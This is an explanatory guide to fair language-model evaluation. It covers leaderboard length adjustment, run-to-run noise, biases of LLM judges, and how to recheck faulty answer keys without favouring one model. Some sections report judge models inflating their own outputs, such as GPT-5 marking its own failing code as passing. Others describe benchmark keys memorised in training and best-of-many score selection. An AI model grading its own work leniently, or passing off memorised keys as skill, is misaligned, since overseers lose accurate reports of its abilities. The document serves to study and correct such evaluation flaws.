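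For example, suppose model A's answers are always twice as long as model B's and win 60% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If g is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of this, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The adjustment therefore removes about 7 of A's 10 percentage points above an even split.

This correction is right if voters simply like long answers. But if A's answers are longer because they include a check that catches mistakes, and voters reward the correct result, the correction would remove a real difference in quality. The method uses only lengths and votes, so it would attribute the same 7 points to length in both cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better.

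The adjustment can also remove too little, because it accounts only for the features it covers. The experimental Maverick fell just three places and still ranked far above the released version, which was 32nd. Omitted features may explain part of the remaining gap and better content another part, but the ranks alone can't separate the two. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and emotional tone, but tone may also correlate with quality.

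Where there is a ground truth, the evaluator can avoid most of this problem by grading accuracy directly and reporting length separately. Where there isn't, an experiment is more informative than adjusting for length. An editor can write a short and a long version of the same answer, with the same claims and reasoning, and show both to the judge. If the long version wins, the judge prefers longer answers. Asking the models for short answers is less reliable, because a model may reason less well when it has to write less.

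### Compare a model with itself

Even with every condition equal, two models will rarely get the same score. To find out how much difference to expect from chance, the evaluator can run one model twice and compare the scores as if they came from different models.

How much results change between repeated runs varies greatly from test to test. On Chen and colleagues' function-calling tasks, ten reruns at temperature zero changed the result on only one to four of the 150 tasks, depending on the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models for specific applications, reports a difference of 5.6 percentage points between two identical runs over 20 cases. When researchers repeated a comparison of two set-ups in a related benchmark, the measured gap typically varied by 14.4 points, and by 32.7 in the worst case.

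Some of this variation comes from the grader. One judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Grading the same answers twice measures only the grader's variation. Another check is to show a judge two copies of one answer, where the only correct verdict is a tie. Gondara and colleagues' Qwen judge called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek 95.8%, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time, usually preferring the first copy.

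Suppose an evaluator runs two models five times each on the same prompts:

| | Five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71%, 74%, 70%, 73%, 72% | 72% |
| Model B | 75%, 73%, 76%, 74%, 77% | 75% |

Model A's score varies by up to 4 points between runs, so a single comparison in which B led by 3 would be weak evidence. Among the 25 ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, the difference ranges from 1 point in A's favor to 7 in B's, and B leads in 22. It matters to look at all the pairings because the runs are numbered arbitrarily. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a case where pairing the runs in order gave a difference of 2.86 points all five times, which looked perfectly stable, while other pairings gave differences that varied by up to 5.71 points. Rerunning the models shows only the random variation in the answers and the grading, and a different set of prompts could still change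 the result.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B without telling the organizers they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was normal statistical noise. That is correct, and it also means a 17-point gap between two different models with similar margins would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring one was better.

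Anyone who can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score benefits from noise. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points by luck, and that this advantage fades as new votes come in. When the test is a fixed set of questions, no new votes arrive to correct the score, so an evaluator who picks the best of several runs should run that version again and report only the new result.

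## Grade the answers without marking down the unfamiliar

A grader can favor one of two models even when both answer the same prompts under the same conditions. Judge models tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own, so a correct answer in an unfamiliar form tends to score lower. Judge models also reject some correct answers because they can't follow the mathematics. A more capable judge makes fewer of these mathematical mistakes, but it can still favor its own answers.

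### Familiar text gets higher scores

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, including a text that someone else wrote. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number. If the n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own answers because it chose their tokens using the same probabilities.

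The surprisal score from the one-word census depends on how often other models give an answer, while perplexity depends on the judge's own probabilities. An answer can therefore be rare among models and still have low perplexity for the judge, especially if the judge wrote it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) is an early test of whether perplexity affects grading. It is now mostly of historical interest, since its main judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models of the same period. The test used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that visitors had already voted on. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

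To look for a cause, the researchers grouped the pairs of answers by how much the two answers differed in perplexity for the judge. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer. Four of the six open models favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than voters did. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

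The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the researchers could not get its perplexities. It also measured judges against voters' preferences, which are a poor guide to accuracy.

Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages, and most judges favored English when the question was in English. For one judge they examined closely, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favored English when the perplexity difference was the same.

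Labels saying who produced an item can also affect its score. In one comparison from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judge's own work averaged 5.16 when labeled as its own and 4.60 when labeled as another model's. Work it had not produced averaged 5.09 and 4.52 under the same two labels, so the label made much more difference than the true source.

This is a good reason to hide the models' names, but hiding them may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

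An unfamiliar writing style seems to affect grades most when there is no definite answer to check. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two judges gave a correct algebra solution similar grades whether the student explained the steps formally or in slang such as "u gotta take away 5", but gave essays substantially lower grades when they were written informally. The similar mathematics grades are limited evidence of fairness, because the judges gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers, which left little room for bias to show, and their scores had almost no correlation with human ones.

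### Judges favor models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also prefer an answer because it holds the same mistaken belief. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

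CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement on one question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that both would pick the same option if each sampled an answer. The formula uses the average over all questions. If every question has K options, then:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1)

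Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each model gives the correct option an average probability of 70%, and there are ten options. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/9, or 0.50. If the observed agreement is 0.65, CAPA is 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1. Nearly every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that two models have a common origin.

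Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. They asked the models each question twice, once with the answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the similarity scores and accuracy. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models right or wrong without a reference answer.

The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers the judge marked right, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge and also deserves a high score. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all remained statistically significant.

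For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B correct, and 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. The judge therefore overrated Llama by 16 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 30, which put the weaker model ahead. These gaps are approximate because the two formats may not be equally hard.

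In an extreme case, this effect could give a copy of the judge a higher score than a more accurate model. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on yes/no questions and accepts only answers that match its own. It will reject every correct answer to the questions it gets wrong. An exact copy of the judge will score 100%, while a model that is 95% accurate, with independent errors, will score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%.

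In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges asked to solve each question first used their own answers as references when grading. This made them better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but less accurate than before when it was wrong.

### Answers that people rate about the same

On open-ended prompts, a judge may clearly prefer one of two answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues investigated this in *Artificial Hivemind*. For each of 50 prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers, and they collected another 25 judgments comparing the answers in each of 10 pairs.

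They compared these ratings with scores from four judge models, six reward models and 56 ordinary language models. Developers train a reward model to predict how people will rate an answer, and use its scores to train other models. The ordinary language models did not grade anything, so the researchers used each model's perplexity on an answer as the score.

All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality, and among answers people disagreed on most, than among all the answers. Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models score equally good answers differently, so that models trained on those scores learn to overvalue one kind of answer.

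Part of the drop among answers of similar quality is expected, because their ratings vary less. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.71. If the ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation is 0.45, even though the judge is just as precise.

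The test suggests that an evaluator should let judges declare a tie, and should not treat a small difference in scores as a difference in quality. It doesn't establish that judges mark down the rarer of two equally good answers.

### Judges that miss correct answers

In mathematics, a judge often has to work out whether two expressions are equal. Ballon and colleagues graded five models' answers to the same 4,181 Omni-MATH problems with GPT-5 mini and with Omni-Judge, an older and cheaper model that the makers of the test had trained for the purpose. Changing the judge changed which model came first:

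| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements. They found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the test itself was not at fault. That figure applies only to the disagreements, which made up 8% of GPT-5's answers, and it doesn't count mistakes that both judges made.

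Most of these errors did not show up in GPT-5's total score, which differed between the judges by only about one percentage point, or 44 answers. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, so GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 191 that Omni-Judge rejected and rejected about 147 that Omni-Judge accepted. These disagreements nearly canceled out for GPT-5, but Gemini's score rose by 6.5 points with the better judge. An evaluator who compares only total scores can easily miss how often two judges disagree.

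In 75 of the 100 sampled disagreements, Omni-Judge failed to work out whether two answers were equivalent. Some cases only required simplifying a fraction, but others were hard. In one, the first answer was n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number, and the second was the sum, over i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. The mathematicians used several language models to help prove that these are equal.

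An easier first step is to try some numbers. For n from 1 to 5, both expressions give 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. A single mismatch would have proved that the expressions are not equivalent. Five matches don't prove that they are always equal, but they give the evaluator a reason to look more closely before marking an unfamiliar expression wrong.

Both judges graded poorly when the right response was something other than a final answer. On 28 problems with missing images, GPT-5 correctly responded that it did not have enough information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On a problem that asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the judge marked it wrong because it did not match the exact value.

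### Give the judge a verified reference

A checked reference answer makes grading easier, because the judge can compare the new answer with it instead of solving the problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested this with exam questions and a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns. With the rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer.

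Agreement among judges who use the same rubric is not evidence that the rubric is complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges given only reference answers mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges' grades doesn't help, because they all make the same error. Removing the references doesn't solve the problem either, because judges without them tend to accept too many wrong answers.

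A judge told to trust the answer key will also reject an answer that is better than the key, as happened with GPT-5 mini on the pairs problem. In Ballon and colleagues' sample, 9 of GPT-5 mini's 12 errors involved a fault in the test.

Other judges rely too little on the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, and recommends finding ways to make them follow it. This would help when the reference is right, but when it is wrong, a judge that ignores it may be the only one to accept a correct answer.

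To handle both cases, an evaluator can ask the judge two separate questions:

1. Does the answer match the reference?
2. Is there a specific reason to think that the reference is wrong or incomplete?

The first verdict gives a provisional grade, and a "yes" on the second sends the prompt for a recheck. For the pairs problem, the judge could report that (9, 2) satisfies the condition but is missing from the key. Asking for a specific reason matters because a judge that can dismiss the key without one may accept whatever it finds familiar.

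The judge should not see how many models gave an answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) list being swayed by majority opinion among twelve biases, and test for it by telling judges that 90% of people believe one answer is better. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that judges move toward earlier scores they are shown, even when told to disregard them. The evaluator should therefore keep surprisal scores, vote counts and earlier grades out of the judge's prompt.

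### Use a stronger judge, or several

On hard problems, it helps if the judge is more capable than the models it grades. Such a judge is hard to find when the evaluator is testing the strongest model available, and using one doesn't remove self-preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. In one task, the judges decided whether code would pass particular unit tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts right. But when its own code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passing 38% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for failing code from other model families.

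Part of this gap may arise because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-5 was an extreme case, though. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 6, and the other ten judges had ratios from 0.8 to 2.2.

Perplexity did not fully explain the bias here either. For the nine open models, the average ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. It was 1.88 when the judges recognized their own outputs and 0.72 when they did not.

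For code, an evaluator can avoid this problem by running the tests. For other tasks, a model should not grade its own answers, and preferably not those of related models. Grading accuracy separately from style also helps. On medical answers, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy.

Another remedy is to combine judges from several model families. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, used eleven open models to grade answers to questions about images, with a reference answer for each question. Two people independently graded 400 of the conversations without seeing the judges' votes. The majority vote of the eleven judges matched the human verdict on 384 of the 400 (96.0%), and the best single judge matched it on 370 (92.5%).

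To measure self-preference, the researchers had every judge grade every model, which let them separate favoritism from ability and leniency:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answers − average score for those answers − judge's average score for all models + overall average

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 70%, while the judges together give them 62%. If this judge averages 60% for all models and the overall average is 55%, its self-preference is 70 − 62 − 60 + 55, or 3 points. Self-preference was positive for all eleven judges and averaged 2.6 points. The largest was 12.9 points, for the smallest model, which was also one of the weakest.

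Other panels have gained less. Kohli's nine judges classified sentences without a reference. On one set of items, their majority scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. A likely reason is that Teja and colleagues' judges only had to compare an answer with a reference. Their errors came partly from leniency and self-preference, which differ between judges and so tend to cancel out. Kohli's judges had to solve the problems themselves and often made the same mistakes.

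The choice of judges matters more than the number. In Kohli's study, five judges provided about 90% of the independent information that nine did. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and that including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

A panel can do worse than a single judge on a correct answer that most judges find unfamiliar. If each of eleven judges has an independent 40% chance of recognizing that an answer is correct, a majority will accept it only 25% of the time. An evaluator looking for unexpected correct answers should therefore check some answers that only a minority of the judges accepted.

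Checking every conversation on which the judges disagree may be too much work. Teja and colleagues' judges were unanimous on only 27.8% of the conversations, or about 111 of the 400. The majority was wrong on one of those and on 15 of the other 289. Reviewing every disagreement would have found nearly all the errors, but would have meant reading almost three quarters of the conversations.

### Check rare answers by hand

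An evaluator who checks a random sample to save time will see mostly common answers. A better method is to group the answers by how unusual they are and sample each group separately. Kohli did something similar by choosing equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 answers, of which 900 are common and 100 are rare. Reviewers check 60 from each group:

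| | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 60 | 60 |
| Right, according to the reviewers | 54 | 20 |
| Right, but rejected by the judge | 1 | 6 |
| Share of right answers rejected | 2% | 30% |

To estimate the figure for all 1,000 answers, the evaluator has to scale each group back to its real size. The common group has about 810 right answers, of which the judge rejected 15. The rare group has about 33, of which it rejected 10. Overall, the judge rejected about 25 of 843 right answers, or 3%, but it rejected almost a third of those in the rare group.

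The 30% comes from only 20 right answers, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. If the decision depends on this figure, the reviewers should check the remaining 40 rare answers. They should also count the wrong answers the judge accepted, because otherwise a judge that accepts every rare answer would look perfect.

The reviewers should not see the model's name, the judge's verdict or the group an answer came from. Knowing that an answer is rare could make them too suspicious of it or too generous.

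People can share the judges' bias toward familiar or polished answers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who assessed annotations sentence by sentence agreed with an AI's about as often as with a person's. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's set and 23.4% the person's, apparently because of the AI's style and structure. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that human interviewers favor candidates whose knowledge and traits resemble their own.

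Human review is therefore most useful when reviewers check particular claims, as they did in the sentence-by-sentence part of that study. If a reviewer rejects a rare answer, the evaluator should ask for the specific error. If the reviewer can't identify one, the evaluator should send the answer to a second specialist before anyone marks it wrong.

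## Recheck the answer key without favouring one model

When an answer key turns out to be wrong, as it did for the pairs problem from Omni-MATH, the evaluator has to correct it. If the evaluator looks for errors only where one model would benefit, the corrections can distort a comparison as badly as the errors did.

### How often an answer that contradicts the key is right

When many strong models contradict a key in the same way, the key is often wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the researchers resolved 63 of these disputes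 and found the key wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

One of the 69 questions is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that the import lowers net exports.

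Correcting these keys can't change the ranking of the twelve models. They all gave the same answers, so 61 corrections add 1.1 percentage points to every score.

Rechecking only the questions where all the models agree on an answer other than the key would miss the errors that could change the ranking. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys, and the twelve models all agreed on an answer other than the faulty key for only 34 of those. On the other 51, at least one model matched the faulty key or the models disagreed with each other, so correcting the key could raise some models' scores and not others'.

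The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many keys are wrong. Unanimous opposition caught 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had found. If it caught the same share of all errors, the 63 it found would be 40% of about 158, while the two searches together have found 114. The true number is probably higher, because obvious errors are easier for both experts and models to catch.

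Besides wrong keys, Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions and grading problems, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presents the MMLU-Redux review, estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The rate varies a lot by subject. In virology, 57% of the reviewed questions had an error, and about a third had a wrong key.

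A single model's disagreement with the key is much weaker evidence. Suppose 2% of the key's answers are wrong. A 95% accurate model will correctly contradict the key on about 1.9% of questions and wrongly contradict it on 4.9%, so it is right in a little over a quarter of its disagreements. For a 70% accurate model, the figure is under 5%.

Agreement from other models raises these odds, but by less than it would if models didn't share errors. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, gave three models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, every answer their program could read was the same option, and it contradicted the key. The researchers treat these questions only as candidates for human review. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared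 with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled answers between questions.

An early version of their software also filled in missing model answers from the key, which made the models seem to agree with it. Fixing that mistake multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

### Two large audits

The makers of a very hard test can underestimate how many of its problems are faulty. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% were. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* says the group was collecting errors as it found them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI would publish new scores after a full human review.

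The new version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. These changes affected 43% of problems in the three lower tiers of difficulty and 38% in the hardest.

Waiting for someone to notice errors works poorly on a test like this, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks just like one that is too hard for the models. Not all of the 147 faults would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but if even half did, a perfect model could have scored no more than 79%.

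A medical audit examined keys in a more systematic way. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ranked twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical tests. They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of 612 questions:

| Questions | Number in the tests | Audited | Key rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 107 | 65 |
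| All twelve models got right | 1,448 | 60, chosen at random | 0 |
| All others | 1,076 | 0 | not known |

The researchers shuffled the audited questions together. Claude saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers or which group the question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined the 136 keys Claude had flagged and rejected 125 of them.

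Most of the rejected keys either had an equally defensible alternative (37) or belonged to questions that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, such as having garbled options (63). The audit classed only 22 as wrong and 3 as outdated.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by moving DeepSeek V4 Flash ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. All twelve models had missed the same 65 of the removed questions, so those could not affect the order. Judging by the scores, V4 Pro had matched the doubtful key on 28 of the other 60 and V4 Flash on 19, so V4 Pro had been getting more credit from questions judged unsound in the audit.

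There could be more than 125 faulty keys. The audit found none in a random sample of 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model got right, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 5%, or about 70 faulty keys. Nobody audited the 1,076 questions in the last row, and no clinician confirmed the audit's verdicts.

### Why checking only disagreements is unfair

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. In discrepancy (or discrepant) analysis, they give a further test, the resolver, only to patients on whom the first two tests disagree. In their review of such methods, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) advise against it because it produces biased estimates. If both tests make the same mistake about a patient, that patient never gets the resolver, and the new test's wrong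 result is counted as correct.

The same thing happens when an evaluator rechecks only the answers that a key marks wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A is truly right on 850 questions, including 40 of those 50. On another 6 of the 50, it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| | Questions | Credit under the original key | Credit after rechecking A's disagreements |
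|---|---|---|---|
| Key correct, A right | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Key correct, A wrong | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, A right | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Key wrong, A gives the same wrong answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Key wrong, A gives a different wrong answer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 816 | 856 |

Model A scores 81.6% under the original key. Someone who rechecks only the 184 answers that disagree with the key will find the 40 that deserved credit and raise the score to 85.6%. The true score is 85.0%. The recheck misses 6 wrong answers that got credit because they match the key.

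An equally accurate model whose answers nobody rechecks stays at 81.6%, so the comparison now shows a four-point gap between the two. This can easily happen by accident, for example if a developer investigates its own model's failures but quotes a competitor's published score.

Giving both models the same treatment removes that gap, but it can still rank the less accurate model first. Suppose model B saw the test in training and memorized many of its keys. Like model A, it is right on 810 of the questions with correct keys. Of the 50 questions with wrong keys, it gives the key's wrong answer on 30 and the right answer on 20. Its true accuracy is 83.0%, and it scores 84.0% under the original key. If the evaluator rechecks each model's own disagreements with the key, B rises to 86.0% and beats A's 85.6%, although A's true accuracy is two points higher.

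Models may well do this in practice. *Are We Done with MMLU?* points out that a model should not be able to give the "correct" answer to a question whose key is wrong, so a model that does may have memorized it.

### A recheck that treats models equally

A fair recheck corrects the key for everyone and looks for errors in both directions:

1. Before looking at any answers, decide what to do about a wrong key, a question with several right answers and a question that is too ambiguous to grade.
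2. Pool the questions on which any of the models disagreed with the key.
3. Add a random sample of the questions on which every model matched the key.
4. Shuffle them and give them to reviewers, who answer each question themselves before seeing the proposed answers. Include the key's answer among these, without saying which one it is or who gave the others.
5. Weight each change by the sampling rate.
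6. Rescore every model.

Including a sample of questions where every model matched the key also keeps reviewers from assuming that every question they see is flawed. If they reject many of these keys, the evaluator should check whether the keys are really wrong or the reviewers have become too suspicious.

The weighting works like this:

corrected score = original score + (1/N) × sum of (change in credit / sampling rate)

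N is the number of questions in the test. The change in credit is +1 if a model gains credit after the recheck, −1 if it loses credit, and 0 otherwise. The sampling rate is the chance that a question was rechecked, so a change found in a one-in-six sample counts six times.

Suppose at least one of models A and B disagrees with the key on 244 questions, including 44 of the 50 where the key is wrong. Both models match the key on the other 756, including the remaining 6 where it is wrong. Reviewers check all 244 disagreements and a random one in six of the agreements, or 126 questions. They would expect to find about one wrong answer in the key among those 126. Suppose they find one.

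The recheck raises model A's score from 816 to 850 by adding 40 answers from the disagreements and subtracting an estimated 6 from the agreements. It lowers model B's score from 840 to 830 by adding 20 answers, subtracting the 24 where B matched a wrong key and A did not, and subtracting the same estimated 6.

| What the evaluator rechecks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 84.0% |
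| A's disagreements only | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Each model's own disagreements | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Pooled disagreements, both models rescored | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Pooled disagreements and a sample of agreements | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| True accuracy | 85.0% | 83.0% |

Pooling has the largest effect on this comparison because, once checking A's disagreements has revealed an error in the key, B loses the credit it got for repeating that error. The sample of agreements changes both scores equally, so it affects the estimate of how accurate the models are but not the gap between them. That estimate is also imprecise, since one error in 126 questions is consistent with anything from 1 to about 30 errors among the 756.

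The sample still matters if the evaluator will reuse the test. If the key is wrong on a question where all the earlier models matched it, a later model that answers correctly will lose a point. The sample gives the evaluator some idea of how often that might happen.

Evidence for this approach in medicine is incomplete. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe versions of discrepancy analysis that also send some of the agreeing cases to the resolver, but say more research is needed to establish whether this removes enough of the bias. The arithmetic above also assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they favour one model's reasoning, weighting their verdicts won't correct that bias.

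With many models, there may be too many disagreements to check in full. The evaluator can then check every question that most models dispute and, say, one in four of those that only a few dispute, counting each change in the second group four times. Skipping the second group can leave wrong keys in place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked only multiple-choice questions on which at most one model matched the key. This turned up two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam, but a wrong key that two models matched would have gone unchecked, and both models would have kept the points.

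Correcting a faulty question is usually better than removing it. If only one model gave the right answer, it gets credit once the key is corrected, but removing the question would discard the evidence that it did better than the others. Most of the FrontierMath faults could be corrected. If two answers are equally defensible, the key can accept both, so only questions with no clear answer need to be removed.

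### A Dutch word puzzle

Van Noord and Voors (2026) noticed the unfairness while analyzing their results for *The Shared Word*, which tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. In one, the clues are a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession, and the answer is "advocaat". A program counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

To find out what kinds of mistakes people and models make, the researchers read every answer marked wrong from one run of each of three models and from one person. Some of these answers fit all three clues. GPT-5.6 Sol had 3 among 28, GPT-5.6 Luna had 3 among 47, and the person had 1 among 79. The third model, a much weaker one, had none among 188. Three answers are worth 1.5 percentage points on a 200-puzzle test, so crediting only the models whose answers they had read would have put the other models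 at a disadvantage.

Van Noord and Voors concluded that checking only a few models' wrong answers was unfair, but all the experiments together had produced 18,866 different wrong answers. So they also reviewed the 532 unread answers that had come up at least six times, and found three that deserved credit. They added these to the key along with four from the first review, and rescored every experiment. The scores changed only slightly.

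Their cutoff still works against rare answers. Each model was given every puzzle with the clues in six different orders, so a model that gave the same unusual answer each time would reach the cutoff on its own, but one that gave it only once or twice might not. About 18,000 answers fell below the cutoff, and if one in a thousand of those were right, there would be 18 more to accept. Checking a random sample of them would give a better estimate.

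Van Noord and Voors had less reason to worry about giving credit by mistake, because they had checked by hand that each intended word fit its clues. An evaluator who reuses an answer key from a website or an old exam can't be sure that its answers are right.

### When models do the rechecking

Using a model to recheck answer keys is much cheaper than hiring experts, but the model's objections need checking too. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the reported errors in papers he knew. In the first, Claude had objected to a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He also found Claude's proposed correction hard to read and too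 reliant on a calibration that the field generally avoids.

Torrey checked too few of the 872 claims to estimate how many were mistaken, but the medical audit used the same model, so its flags also deserve some caution. The audit's reviewers rejected none of the 60 keys that all twelve models had matched, which suggests that they don't object to everything. But those questions were easy, so the result is little evidence of how reliable the reviewers are on hard ones.

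The reviewing model is also most likely to share the tested models' mistakes on hard questions. All twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. On 45 of those 94, the second reviewer also gave that answer and rejected the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal say these questions warrant review and do not treat them as confirmed errors.

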